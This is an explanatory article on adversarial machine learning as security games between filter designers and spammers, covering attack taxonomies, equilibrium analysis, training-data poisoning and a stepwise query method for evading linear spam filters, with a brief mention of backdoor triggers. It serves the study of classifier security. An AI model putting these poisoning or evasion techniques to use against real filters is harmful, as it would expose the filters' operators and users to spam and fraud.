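# Security games between attacker and defender in machine learning, and the role of access to training data

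## What is a security game for a learning system?

A security game is a mathematical model of a contest between someone who builds a protective system and someone who wants to defeat it. In machine learning the protective system is usually a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into harmful and harmless after learning the difference from examples. Spam filters, virus scanners and network intrusion detectors all work this way. An attacker can attack such a program through the inputs it classifies or the examples it learns from. Adversarial machine learning is the study of both kinds of attack.

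Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, repeat an old comparison between security and chess, in which a strategy is only as good as the player's guess about the opponent's reply. A group at Berkeley turned the comparison into a formal model. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, sorted attacks by access to the training data, the kind of error the attacker wants and the breadth of the target. They argued that access to the training data determines the structure of the game. Judging that claim requires some terms from statistics, game theory and computer security, and a spam filter can illustrate nearly all of them.

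### A filter that learns from labelled mail

Suppose a company collects ten thousand old messages and has someone mark each one as spam or legitimate. The marks are labels, and the labelled collection is the training set. According to Huang and colleagues, SpamBayes, an open-source filter that the Berkeley group studied closely, gives each word a spam score based on how often it appears in the spam and in the legitimate mail of such a set. When a new message arrives, the filter combines the scores of its words as if each were independent evidence, then compares the result with two thresholds. It classifies the message as spam if the result is above the higher threshold, legitimate if it is below the lower one, and "unsure" if it is in between. Most filters use a single threshold to separate mail the user sees from mail the user doesn't, and the games below assume a single threshold too.

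A filter of this kind can block a legitimate message, which is a false positive, or let a spam message through, which is a false negative. (The "positive" class is the harmful one, as in a medical test.) The two errors rarely matter equally. If blocking a customer's order costs the company ten times as much as letting an advertisement into the inbox, a filter that misses thirty spam messages and blocks two orders has a total cost of 50. That is better than a filter that misses five and blocks six, which has a total cost of 65. True costs are often hard to specify exactly, so learning programs use a substitute called a loss function, which assigns a number to each prediction according to how wrong it is.

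The learning procedure and its product are easy to confuse. Barreno and colleagues write H for the procedure and f for the hypothesis, the particular filter that H produces from a training set X, so that f = H(X). H might be "score words the way SpamBayes does, and block above this threshold". f is the finished table of scores. Run the same H on the mail of a law firm and of a jeweller and two different filters come out: the word "watch" counts against a message at the law firm and probably in its favour at the jeweller. One very common H looks through a class of candidate hypotheses and selects the f that minimises

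Σ ℓ(y, f(x)) + λρ(f)

where the sum runs over the training messages x with their labels y, ℓ is the loss, ρ(f) measures how complicated the hypothesis is, and λ sets how heavily complexity counts. Without the complexity term, the procedure might pick a filter that fits every accident of the old mail and does badly on anything new.

The defender in a security game chooses the procedure H but does not directly choose the filter f, which also depends on the data. Anyone who can change the data can therefore change f without changing H.

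### Stationarity, and why an attacker breaks it

Minimising the loss on old mail only makes sense if future mail resembles it. The usual formal version of this condition is the stationarity assumption, P_T = P_E, where P_T is the probability distribution that the training mail comes from and P_E (the evaluation distribution) is the one that the mail the filter classifies in use comes from. Under this assumption, low loss on a large training set is decent evidence of low loss later.

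Mail drifts even without an attacker, as companies take on new customers and people change how they write. That drift has no particular connection with the filter's weak points, whereas an attacker looks for them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) shows how much this matters with the example of a system that fails on one random input in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of exposing the failure, so for ordinary purposes the system looks perfect. An attacker who finds the bad input can send it repeatedly, which moves P_E and raises the failure rate on the attacker's mail to 100 per cent without any change to the filter.

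An attacker can also manipulate P_T. Barreno and colleagues imagine a spammer who plans to send the message "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and knows that the target's filter retrains on recent mail. The spammer first sends harmless messages such as "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The meaning is different but the words are the same, so a filter that only registers which words occur can't tell the two messages apart. Once the filter has retrained on the decoys as legitimate mail, the real spam has a better chance of getting through. The attack works only if the filter retrains before the campaign starts, and it is less effective for words that already strongly indicate spam, such as "Viagra".

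Huang and colleagues call violations of stationarity "the fundamental vulnerability of learning algorithms". They also point to a related assumption, that data points are independent of one another, which fails when one person writes a thousand messages to a common plan. Both assumptions are useful in ordinary statistics because procedures that assume more can learn from less data, but each one gives an attacker something to violate.

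### Players, moves and costs

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, game theory studies situations in which the outcome of one agent's action depends on the actions of all the others. Specifying a game means stating who the players are, what moves each has, in what order they move, what each knows when moving, and what each gains or loses from each outcome.

For the spam filter, the players are usually the company and a spammer, though this is a modelling decision. *A Game Theoretic Model of Spam E-Mailing* (Androutsopoulos, Magirou and Vassilakis, 2005) instead treats spam senders and e-mail users as two players, each a whole community, and uses the model to predict the behaviour they would settle into and to tune filters accordingly. In the Berkeley version, the defender's move is to choose H, and the attacker's move is to choose a procedure for producing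 data. A procedure can include conditional steps ("if the filter blocks this word, misspell it"), so a single move may cover a long campaign.

On costs, Barreno and colleagues mostly assume that whatever hurts the defender helps the attacker to the same degree. A game with this property is zero-sum. They adopt it for ease of exposition and note that their arguments extend to other cost functions. (The phrase "security game" also names a separate family of models for placing guards and patrols, such as the randomised checkpoints at Los Angeles airport, which Sinha, Fang and colleagues (2018), in *Stackelberg Security Games*, survey.)

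A small example with invented numbers introduces the remaining terms. The company can install a filter that checks words or one that checks links, and the spammer has time to disguise either the words or the links. Each cell gives the number of spam messages per hundred that reach an inbox, which the company wants to minimize and the spammer wants to maximize.

| | Spammer disguises words | Spammer disguises links |
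|---|---|---|
| Company uses word filter | 50 | 10 |
| Company uses link filter | 20 | 40 |

A player's best response is the move that serves them best given the other player's move. The spammer's best response to the word filter is to disguise words (50 rather than 10). The company's best response to disguised words is the link filter (20 rather than 50).

In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to a move, and the other, the follower, sees it and responds. If the company leads, it has to expect 50 with the word filter and 40 with the link filter, so it installs the link filter. If the spammer leads, disguising words yields 20 and disguising links yields 10, so the spammer disguises words. The table is the same in both cases, but the amount of spam is half as large when the spammer moves first.

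A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. No cell of the table is an equilibrium, because in each one either the company would do better by switching filters or the spammer would do better by switching disguises. An equilibrium exists once the players can use mixed strategies, which means choosing at random with fixed probabilities. If the company uses the word filter a third of the time, disguised words yield an average of ⅓ × 50 + ⅔ × 20 = 30 and disguised links yield ⅓ × 10 + ⅔ × 40 = 30, so the spammer can do no better than 30. If the spammer uses each disguise half the time, the average is also 30 with either filter, so the company can't gain by switching either, and the two mixed strategies form an equilibrium.

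The company can announce its odds without doing worse, as long as the spammer cannot see which filter will judge a given message. The spammer's best reply still yields 30, compared with 40 if the company leads by committing to a single filter. In any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves, the odds that best protect the defender against a follower who knows them are also equilibrium odds. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) reports a similar result for a richer model of spam and fraud detection. The defender's equilibrium strategy there minimises the worst-case loss, so it has the same character whether the game is modelled as Stackelberg or Nash. The paper treats the Stackelberg game as the natural model when the attacker can observe the defender's strategy, and Nash equilibrium as the better fit when the attacker's information is imperfect.

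Real filters also block legitimate mail, which hurts the company without helping an ordinary spammer, so the game is not strictly zero-sum, but it can often be analysed as if it were. Suppose the word filter blocks enough legitimate mail to add 6 to the company's cost in both cells of its row. The spammer's preferences between disguises don't change, so the company's equilibrium odds stay at one third, while the spammer's shift to 40 per cent on words. Adding the same 6 to the spammer's gain would make the game zero-sum without changing anyone's best response. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016), where the attacker randomises over attacks and the defender over classifiers, calls two games with matching best responses "best-response equivalent". This adjustment fails if the extra cost also depends on what the attacker does, for instance when a merchant wants a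 competitor's mail blocked.

John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and moves has an equilibrium in mixed strategies (Wikipedia, *Game theory*). The theorem does not directly apply to most learning procedures, because they usually have continuous settings, such as λ, which give the defender infinitely many moves.

### Threat models and Kerckhoffs' principle

The table took the spammer's options and knowledge as given. In practice, somebody has to specify them in a threat model, which Carlini and colleagues describe as a set of assumptions about the adversary's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A threat model for the company's filter might assume that an outsider wants to deliver one advertisement, knows which filter the company runs, and can write any text, but cannot label mail or control the message's route or arrival time. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in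 Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) uses the same three categories, and distinguishes knowledge from capability by whether the attacker can only see something or can also alter it. It observes that research tends to treat each item as either present or absent, and argues that threat models should also account for the attacker's costs.

Carlini and colleagues argue that a defence without a threat model makes no testable claim. The filter cannot be secure against everything, because an attacker with no limits could rewrite its stored numbers. If the company claims that the filter withstands spam with up to five altered words, a spam with fifty altered words that gets through is worth knowing about but does not disprove the claim.

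The most disputed part of a security game is how much the attacker knows. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, which sets out the terminology of the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) distinguish white-box attacks, where the attacker knows everything about the system, from black-box attacks, where the attacker knows little or nothing and can at most submit inputs and see the answers. Gray-box attacks fall in between. They consider black-box attacks the most practical, and say the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test systems against the worst case.

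The preference for the worst case is much older than machine learning. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers, one of which was that it should cause no trouble if the enemy stole the system. Claude Shannon's version was "the enemy knows the system". Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, gives the modern form, that security must rest on the choice of key alone and everything else should count as public.

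For learning systems, this means assuming that the attacker knows H. This is true of SpamBayes, because anyone can download its source code. The table shows why the assumption matters. A company that tests its word filter only on spam with disguised links will measure 10, but a spammer who knows about the filter will get 50. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence, and say that most published defences are quickly broken largely because defences are hard to evaluate properly.

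Kerckhoffs's principle lets the defender keep a key secret, but it is not obvious what the equivalent would be in a spam filter. Carlini and colleagues accept a secret if the defender can easily replace it and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Fresh randomness meets both conditions, provided the odds are treated as public, so the company's one-third mixture is legitimate. A fixed random number added to every output fails the second condition, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. Even good randomness lacks the theoretical support that a cryptographic key has. Huang and colleagues knew of no strong guarantees from randomness in security applications, and Vassilev and colleagues note that the widely used learning algorithms have no information-theoretic security proofs.

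The other candidate for the key is the training data. Huang and colleagues think it is more reasonable to assume limits on what the attacker knows about the data, because organisations often protect user data anyway. They warn that an attacker who knows the algorithm, the features and all the data can rebuild the filter exactly, and that this model may be too pessimistic to be useful. But training data makes a poor key. The company cannot replace ten thousand representative messages after every leak, and Barreno and colleagues point out that data which fairly represents the outside world is hard to keep secret. A spammer who writes to the company may also already know part of its next training set.

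## How did a taxonomy of attacks become a game?

The Berkeley group started with a taxonomy of attacks and added the game about two years later. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) used the example of a network intrusion detector, a program that learns to label each network event as normal or as an intrusion. They used "attack" only for attempts to defeat the learning program, and "intrusion" for attempts to break into the computers it protects. They classified attacks by three properties, which they called axes.

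### The three axes

Influence describes the attacker's access to the training data. In a causative attack, the attacker has some control over that data. In an exploratory attack, the attacker has none and can only send test inputs to the trained system or study it offline.

The security violation is the kind of harm an attack does. An integrity attack gets harmful input accepted as a false negative. An availability attack stops the system from working for legitimate users.

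Specificity describes how narrow the attacker's goal is. A targeted attacker needs the system to get one particular input, or a handful, wrong, while an indiscriminate attacker accepts any error within a broad class. The 2006 paper treats specificity as a continuum, and in 2010 Barreno and colleagues said the same of all three axes. But influence has a natural break at zero, since an attacker controls either some of the training data or none.

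The definition of an availability attack narrowed between 2006 and 2010. In 2006 it covered any attack that causes so many errors, false negatives as well as false positives, that the system becomes "effectively unusable". In 2010 it meant denial of service, usually through false positives. Suppose an attacker ruins a filter so thoroughly that it delivers nearly all spam, while real mail still arrives. This is an availability attack under the 2006 definition, because the owner might as well switch the filter off, but it looks like a very successful integrity attack under the 2010 one. The narrower definition suits a game better, because a false positive concerns a single message and can carry a penalty, whereas "unusable" is a judgement on the filter's whole record. Huang and colleagues returned to the broad definition in 2011, but a few lines later they explained availability by false positives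 alone.

Game theory appears in the 2006 paper mostly as a suggestion. Barreno and colleagues knew of a game that Dalvi and others published in 2004, in which the learner is penalized for measuring each feature of the data and the adversary is penalized for changing it. They called game-theoretic concepts a promising direction, and listed among their open problems whether game theory could be used to find a strategy for retraining securely.

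Their table of defences, which they described as speculative, was already split along the influence axis. It lists regularisation, the complexity penalty λρ(f) in the learning formula, for every causative class and hiding information from the attacker for the exploratory classes. The recommended defence barely depended on whether the attack violated integrity or availability.

### Eight attacks on a spam filter

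The game appears in Barreno's 2008 doctoral thesis, *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, and in a journal article that Barreno and colleagues submitted in spring 2008 and published, after revision, in 2010. Both treat the taxonomy's three axes as independent, so two options on each axis give eight classes of attack. The article illustrates these classes with four stories about a spam filter, each in a targeted and an indiscriminate version.

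| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Causative, targeted | Teach the filter to accept one planned spam message | Teach the filter to block one particular legitimate message |
| Causative, indiscriminate | Teach the filter to accept any one of many variants | Teach the filter to block normal mail in general |
| Exploratory, targeted | Disguise one chosen spam message | Flood one chosen inbox with replies |
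| Exploratory, indiscriminate | Disguise many spam messages and see which get through | Flood any of several inboxes with replies |

The causative integrity attack, "the spam foretold", is the one that uses the watch advertisement and its harmless decoys. A spammer with one fixed sales pitch is running the targeted version. The attack is indiscriminate if the spammer's software can produce many variants, since only one of them has to get through.

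In "the rogue filter", a causative availability attack, the spammer adds ordinary words to messages that are obviously spam. After training on these messages, the filter treats the ordinary words as signs of spam and starts blocking legitimate mail that contains them. The attacker has to get the messages into the training set, and Barreno and colleagues consider this realistic in many cases because the defender trains on all available mail. Huang and colleagues explain that the spammer benefits because a user who keeps losing legitimate messages is likely to disable the filter, and will then see the advertisements.

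In the exploratory integrity attack, "the shifty spammer" disguises the spam without changing the filter, for example by altering the headers or replacing common spam words with rarer synonyms. The spammer may have no way of finding out whether a message arrived, and a heavily disguised advertisement may sell less. A spammer who tries many campaigns to see which ones pass also risks looking suspicious because of the number of attempts.

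In "the mistaken identity", the exploratory availability attack, the spammer puts the victim's address in the "From" line of a huge spam campaign. The victim then gets so many bounced messages, automatic holiday replies and angry letters that finding real mail among them becomes impractical. "Targeted" here means that the attacker chooses a particular person rather than a particular message, since the flood affects the whole inbox.

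That last story doesn't fit the scheme well. Bounced messages are not spam, so a filter that delivers them has made no mistake. Barreno gives a better example for intrusion detectors: the attacker sends intrusions that appear to come from an innocent machine, and the detector blocks that machine. Even so, Barreno and colleagues found few attacks of this class on the learning part of a system. They suspected that an attacker who wants to deny service but cannot influence training has easier ways to do it.

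For years, this class had few examples. Biggio and Roli left the corresponding cell of their table empty in *Wild Patterns* (2018). By 2025, Vassilev and colleagues could fill it with energy-latency attacks, which increase the computation a neural network needs to answer and require only query access. The 2010 article had sketched a similar attack, in which an attacker sends many pictures to a filter with slow image analysis so that mail backs up.

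All eight combinations make sense, but attackers have not found them equally useful. According to Huang and colleagues, the attacks that spammers were known to use against working filters tended to be exploratory integrity attacks. Barreno describes using the taxonomy to find parts of it that had received little attention, which led the group to two causative availability attacks on SpamBayes.

### The two games, move by move

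The games put these attacks into a fixed order of play. H is the defender's learning procedure, A_T and A_E are the attacker's procedures for shaping the training and the evaluation data, and C is a cost function. The bold line marks the only step of the evaluation that differs between the games.

| | Exploratory game | Causative game |
|---|---|---|
| Defender's move | Choose H | Choose H |
| Attacker's move | Choose A_E | Choose A_T and A_E |
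| Evaluation, step 1 | **Reveal P_T** | **Compute P_T ← A_T** |
| Step 2 | Sample training set X from P_T | Sample training set X from P_T |
| Step 3 | Compute f ← H(X) | Compute f ← H(X) |
| Step 4 | Compute P_E ← A_E(X, f) | Compute P_E ← A_E(X, f) |
| Step 5 | Sample evaluation set E from P_E | Sample evaluation set E from P_E |
| Step 6 | Add up C(x, f(x), y) over all (x, y) in E | Add up C(x, f(x), y) over all (x, y) in E |

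Each player chooses one procedure, and the rest of the game is calculation. In the exploratory game, the training mail comes from a fixed source that the attacker cannot alter and the players may not know. The company's procedure turns a sample of this mail into a filter f. The attacker's procedure A_E then takes the sample and the filter as inputs and produces the source of the mail that the filter will receive.

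An attacker who "moves" before any mail has arrived can still react to the filter, because the move is a plan, such as looking up the words that f scores as most innocent and adding them to the spam. The notation A_E(X, f) describes the best-informed attacker possible. In practice, as Barreno and colleagues note, the attacker may know only part of X, or may have to learn about f by sending it messages and seeing how it classifies them.

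In the causative game the training distribution comes from A_T. The protocol gives A_T no inputs, since at that point there is no training set to read and no filter to inspect. But the attacker moves after the defender and can design the decoys to suit H. Huang and colleagues add that when the defender trains in a single batch, the attacker has no need of a training procedure that adapts as it goes, unless the source of the data drifts. (An iterated version, in which the players repeat the game and add up their costs, is where adaptation becomes interesting.)

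Changing that one line lets the attacker influence f. In the exploratory game, the attacker chooses the mail that the filter classifies, but the defender's procedure produces the filter from clean data. In the causative game, the attacker can cause the procedure to produce a bad filter and then send mail that exploits it. Barreno calls causative attacks "more fundamentally learning attacks" because many kinds of system do badly on cleverly modified input, but only one that learns from data can be taught a wrong rule. Barreno does not dismiss exploratory attacks, because learned filters have regularities of their own that an attacker can exploit.

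### From axes to costs

Influence determines which moves are available and the order in which they take effect. Barreno and colleagues use the other two axes to define the cost function, which takes a message x, the filter's classification f(x) and the true label y. The security violation determines which kind of error has a high cost, and the specificity determines how many messages have that cost.

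Take an attacker who wants one forged invoice to reach a company's accounts department, which makes this a targeted integrity attack. With invented numbers, the company's costs might be:

| Targeted integrity attack | Filter blocks it | Filter delivers it |
|---|---|---|
| The forged invoice | 0 | 100 |
| Any other spam message | 0 | 1 |
| Any legitimate message | 1 | 0 |

A saboteur who wants the company to lose as much of its real mail as possible is running an indiscriminate availability attack, and the high cost moves to the other column and spreads over a whole class:

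| Indiscriminate availability attack | Filter blocks it | Filter delivers it |
|---|---|---|
| Any spam message | 0 | 1 |
| Any legitimate message | 10 | 0 |

Now suppose the evaluation set contains 600 spam messages, including the invoice, and 400 legitimate ones. Filter A delivers the invoice, blocks all the other spam and blocks 4 legitimate messages. Filter B blocks the invoice but delivers 30 other spam messages and blocks 40 legitimate ones.

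| | Cost against the forger | Cost against the saboteur |
|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 100 + 4 × 1 = 104 | 1 + 4 × 10 = 41 |
| Filter B | 30 × 1 + 40 × 1 = 70 | 30 × 1 + 40 × 10 = 430 |

Filter A is the worse choice against the forger but a much better one against the saboteur, even though its outputs are the same in both columns. Ranking filters by security therefore makes little sense until we specify what the attacker wants.

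The small entries in the tables also matter. If the forger's table held only the 100, with zeros elsewhere, the company could reduce its cost to zero by blocking all mail. If the saboteur's table held only the 10, the company could do so by delivering all mail. The cost of blocking legitimate mail also keeps the forger's game from being strictly zero-sum, as it did with the word filter.

Either table can be used with either game. The forger can disguise the invoice, which is an exploratory attack, or send decoys in advance, which is a causative attack, and a delivered invoice costs the company 100 in both cases. Combining the two protocols with four shapes of cost function reproduces the taxonomy's eight classes.

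The mistaken identity attack also fits the game awkwardly. To count the harm, the company would have to assign a cost to delivering a bounced message, even though delivering it is the correct decision. The cost function allows this because the cost can depend on the message x. But adding up costs message by message is a crude way to describe the harm to an inbox that works tolerably with fifty stray replies but is unusable with fifty thousand.

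### One protocol, and a third kind of violation

In 2011 Huang and colleagues replaced the two games with one:

1. The defender chooses H.
2. The attacker chooses A_T and A_E, possibly with knowledge of H.
3. Learning: the defender obtains a training set, with contamination from A_T, and computes f.
4. Evaluation: the defender obtains an evaluation set, with contamination from A_E, and compares f(x) with y for every message in it.

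In the merged game, an exploratory attack is one in which the attacker doesn't use A_T. The game also covers an attacker who can only poison the training data. In the SpamBayes case, for example, someone who wants legitimate mail blocked can plant training messages but doesn't write the legitimate mail that arrives later, so this attacker doesn't use A_E.

The 2011 version of the game is more realistic than the 2010 protocol because the attacker only "contaminates" the training data. In the 2010 protocol, A_T outputs the entire training distribution, as if the attacker wrote all the mail. The 2011 version starts from the true distribution and lets the attacker interfere with samples from it, either by inserting a limited number of points or by altering many points to a limited degree.

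Merging the two protocols also changes how the influence axis looks. Exploratory and causative attacks seem to be separate games under two protocols, but under one, the exploratory game is the causative game without one move. An attacker who gains access to the training data therefore keeps every earlier option. Huang and colleagues still say that the influence axis determines the structure of the game and the legal moves. *A Framework for Secure Learning* (2019), a chapter of the group's later book, repeats that the taxonomy determines the game's structure and its cost model.

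The other addition of 2011 was privacy, a third kind of security violation in which the attacker wants information, such as the contents of the training data. An exploratory attacker might probe a released model for this information, and a causative attacker might plant training examples that make the system reveal something about the other examples. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues had remarked that knowing the boundary between accepted and rejected inputs might let an adversary infer confidential information about the training set, but they did not include this in the axes of their taxonomy.

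Adding privacy violations increases the number of attack classes from eight to twelve, but they fit the game poorly. The last step of the protocol compares the filter's verdicts with the truth, so it would show no loss if a filter classified every message correctly but leaked a customer's medical history. Huang and colleagues call privacy violations qualitatively different from the other two kinds and discuss them separately.

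### What the axes leave out

Two attackers in the same one of the eight classes can have very different chances of success. One spammer might know every word score in the filter and be able to send a million messages, while another knows only that some filter exists and has only an afternoon to attack it. The taxonomy's axes don't distinguish between them, and although the Berkeley papers discuss what attackers know and can do, they treat this as part of each application's threat model, outside the taxonomy.

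In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017; journal version 2014), Biggio, Fumera and Roli of the University of Cagliari turned those discussions into a checklist. They observed that earlier work had treated the attacker's knowledge only qualitatively, and they divided it into five items: the training data; the features; the learning procedure and the type of decision rule; the trained rule with its parameters; and any feedback the classifier gives.

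Biggio and colleagues described the attacker's capability in four parts: the Berkeley influence axis, whether the attack changes the proportions of harmful and harmless data, how many and which samples of each class the attacker controls, and which features the attacker can change and how far. A spammer might be able to double the share of spam in the company's mail and write every word of that spam, yet be unable to edit any customer's letter. The 2010 axes classify all of this only as "causative" or "exploratory". Biggio and colleagues include these details in the training and evaluation distributions, assuming that whatever the attack doesn't touch stays as it was in the original data.

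Biggio and Roli gave the model its more compact form, organized by goal, knowledge and capability. They kept all the old axes, putting security violation and specificity under goal, and influence under capability, along with the limits on how the attacker can manipulate data.

The attacker's goal also gains a component, error specificity, which matters once a classifier has more than two classes. An attacker might need a stop sign to be classified specifically as a speed-limit sign, or might accept any wrong answer. Some authors call the first kind of attacker "targeted", but Biggio and Roli warn that this can be confused with the word's older sense, which concerns the choice of inputs.

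With the three headings filled in, the best attack is the solution of an optimisation problem:

choose D′ from Φ(D) so as to maximise G(D′, θ)

D is the set of samples the attacker starts with, and Φ(D) is the set of modified versions that the attacker's capability permits. θ is what the attacker knows, and G measures how well the modified samples, D′, serve the attacker's goal. For the shifty spammer, D might be one advertisement and Φ(D) every version with at most five words changed. θ would be the word scores, if the spammer has them, and G the filter's confidence that the message is legitimate. In a poisoning attack, D′ consists of training messages, and G measures the damage they do to the resulting filter.

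Attackers who lack some part of θ can often find a substitute. A spammer without the company's training mail can collect similar mail elsewhere, train a filter on it and design the attack against this copy. Biggio and Roli also object to the idea of an attacker with no knowledge at all. Anyone attacking a malware detector knows what it is for and needs some idea of which features it uses. For example, adding code that never runs won't help a program evade a detector that classifies programs by their behavior when run.

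That covers the attacker's knowledge and budget, in the sense of how much the attacker can change. The attacker's costs get less attention. Suppose an advertisement earns the spammer 100 as written and loses 15 with each disguised word. If Φ(D) permits up to five disguised words, a filter that can be beaten with one and a filter that takes five both count as beaten, although the spammer earns 85 against the first and only 25 against the second. A modeller could include such losses in G, and Biggio and colleagues give an example in which the attacker tries to keep the number of queries low. But none of the three headings requires the modeller to specify the attacker's costs, so a modeller can fill in all three without including them.

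The formula also models only one player, the attacker. It gives the attacker's best response to a defender whose choice is already fixed, which corresponds to the attacker's move in the Berkeley protocol. The defender acts outside the formula, in a design cycle that Biggio and Roli recommend. Before releasing the system, the designer simulates the attack, measures the damage, adds a countermeasure if the damage is serious, and repeats the process. The formula does not determine whether or where this cycle ends.

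In the current NIST terminology, Vassilev and colleagues take the same approach but list more capabilities. They classify attacks by the stage of learning at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Four of the six capabilities are control of the training data, test data, model and source code. The other two are query access and a limit on whether the attacker can set the labels. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a hidden trigger during training and presents it later. This requires control of both training and test data, so in the Berkeley game it uses A_T and A_E together. Control of the model or source code has no counterpart in that game. An attacker who edits the stored parameters changes f without changing the training set, and one who edits the source code changes H, which the defender is supposed to choose.

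## What can an attacker do without touching the training data?

In the exploratory game, the attacker can only choose what to send to a filter that has already learned from clean data. The attacker still moves last, may be able to study the filter first, and often needs only one version of a message to be accepted. How much these advantages help depends mostly on how hard it is to change a message and on what the attacker knows.

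### The cheapest disguise

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, gave the attacker a price list. Each change to a message has a cost, each delivered spam message earns a fixed reward, and the spammer disguises a message only if the cheapest sufficient disguise costs less than the reward. They assume that nobody has tampered with the training set, so the game is exploratory. (The survey by Dasgupta and Collins (2019), *A Survey of Game Theoretic Approaches for Adversarial Machine Learning*, lists it as causative, which doesn't fit that assumption.)

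The defender starts with a naive Bayes filter, which also adds up word scores and compares the total with a threshold. A word's score is the logarithm of how many times more likely the word is in spam than in legitimate mail. Suppose a message is 5 points over the threshold. One change lowers the score by 5 at a cost of 4, another lowers it by 3 at a cost of 2, and a third lowers it by 2 at a cost of 1. The two smaller changes together remove the 5 points at a cost of 3, so the spammer makes those two if a delivery is worth more than 3. With thousands of words, this becomes a knapsack problem, for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Rounding the scores makes it manageable, and the slowest version of Dalvi and colleagues' program took about half a second per message on average.

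The defender knows the price list too, and can work out how each spam message would look after its disguise. For an incoming message x′, the improved filter computes the probability that a spammer would have sent it:

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam) + I(x′) · P(x′ | spam)

The sum runs over all spam messages x whose cheapest affordable disguise is x′. I(x′) is 1 if the spammer would send x′ unaltered, because the old filter accepts it or no disguise is affordable, and 0 otherwise. The filter compares this probability with the probability of x′ as legitimate mail, as before.

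Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on a linguistics mailing list with 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. A delivery was worth 20 to the spammer and a changed word usually cost 1. With a penalty of 10 for blocking a legitimate message, the filters let through this much spam:

| | Ordinary filter | Anticipating filter |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 94 | not measured |
| Spammer adds words | 481 | 93 |
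| Spammer adds words and pays by length | 477 | 94 |
| Spammer swaps in synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Neither filter blocked more than two legitimate messages. The anticipating filter did well in these tests, but against a spammer who still believes that the old filter is running. Dalvi and colleagues build that belief into the model, so the spammer never adapts to the new filter. They do this because a full equilibrium would be infeasible to compute, as the number of possible strategies is doubly exponential in the number of features. They prove that an equilibrium exists when every change to a message either costs one unit or is impossible, and leave the general case open.

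I(x′) is 0 for blatant spam that had a worthwhile disguise, because a rational spammer would have disguised it. Such a message can't be the disguise of some other spam either, because the ordinary filter blocks it. The anticipating filter therefore assigns it zero probability of being spam and delivers it. In the word-adding test, all 481 messages got past the ordinary filter, so the 387 it used to catch all had worthwhile disguises. By the formula, the anticipating filter would have delivered all 387 if the spammers had sent them as written. Dalvi and colleagues didn't run that test, but they did notice a benefit of the same effect, that legitimate messages resembling undisguised spam now get through.

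So this defence loses nearly everything if nobody attacks, and the spammer's best response to it is to stop bothering with disguises.

Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for many rounds, with a spammer who fits a new naive Bayes model to the current filter's decisions each time. In the word-adding version, the players never settled on fixed strategies. Spammers added words typical of legitimate messages, the words lost their value, the spammers dropped them, and the words regained their value. The filter's performance alternated between two levels.

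### How many queries does an attacker need?

The spammer in that model knows every word score. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, considered this unrealistic and asked what an attacker could discover just by submitting messages and seeing which ones the filter blocks. Their attacker starts with one blocked message, one accepted message and an ideal message, such as the best possible sales pitch. The attacker tries to find the accepted message closest to the ideal, or one whose distance from the ideal is within a fixed factor of the minimum. The number of messages submitted may grow only polynomially with the number of features and the length of the filter's description.

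Some filters defeat every such method. If a filter accepts exactly two messages and the attacker knows the more expensive one, finding the other takes luck or an exponential search. Linear filters, which add up weighted features and compare the sum with a threshold, are much easier. Naive Bayes is one of them. If the features can take any numerical value, the attack goes like this:

1. Turn the blocked message into the accepted one, a feature at a time. At some step the verdict flips, so the feature changed at that step must carry weight.
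2. Adjust that feature by repeated halving until the message sits almost exactly on the threshold.
3. From there, change each other feature until the verdict flips. The distance needed reveals the feature's relative weight.
4. Return to the ideal message and change only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost, just far enough for the filter to accept the message.

The attacker can get as close to the minimum cost as they like. Changing one feature is enough because cost is proportional to the size of the change, so changing a second feature would achieve less than an equally costly change to the best one.

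A word is either in a message or not, so the attacker can't change it by degrees. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the filter's verdict is NP-complete, but the attacker can manage without knowing this. The attacker starts with a message the filter accepts and compares it with the message they most want to send. They repeatedly remove a difference between the two, or replace two differences with one, and keep each step that the filter still accepts. When no step works any more, the remaining differences number at most twice the minimum needed to pass the filter, as long as all word changes are equally undesirable to the attacker.

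Lowd and Meek trained two linear filters, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, on 500,000 Hotmail messages labelled by their recipients. An attacker limited to 1,000 common words needed a median of 25,000 queries against naive Bayes and 10,000 against maximum entropy. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the medians were 261,000 and 119,000. More than half of the resulting messages had a cost within 17 per cent of the minimum, and none exceeded the minimum by more than 50 per cent. These figures exclude the 16 per cent of runs against naive Bayes and 28 per cent against maximum entropy in which swapping words in the body never changed the filter's classification.

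Ten thousand test messages would be hard to send unnoticed, but Lowd and Meek's model puts no penalty on queries and assumes the filter stays fixed during the attack. They designed their algorithm to be easy to analyse, and expected that someone who knew about spam would need far fewer queries. They left open whether what the attacker learned would still be useful if the filter were retrained often. Still, a defender cannot rely on secret weights to protect a linear filter, because an attacker can learn what they need from its verdicts.

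### Prediction games

Dalvi and colleagues never worked out the spammer's best reply to the anticipating filter; even in their repeated game, the spammer replies to a naive Bayes copy of it. In two later papers, researchers in Potsdam looked for filters that would still be sensible after the attacker had replied to them. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) has the defender move first, and *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) has both players move at once.

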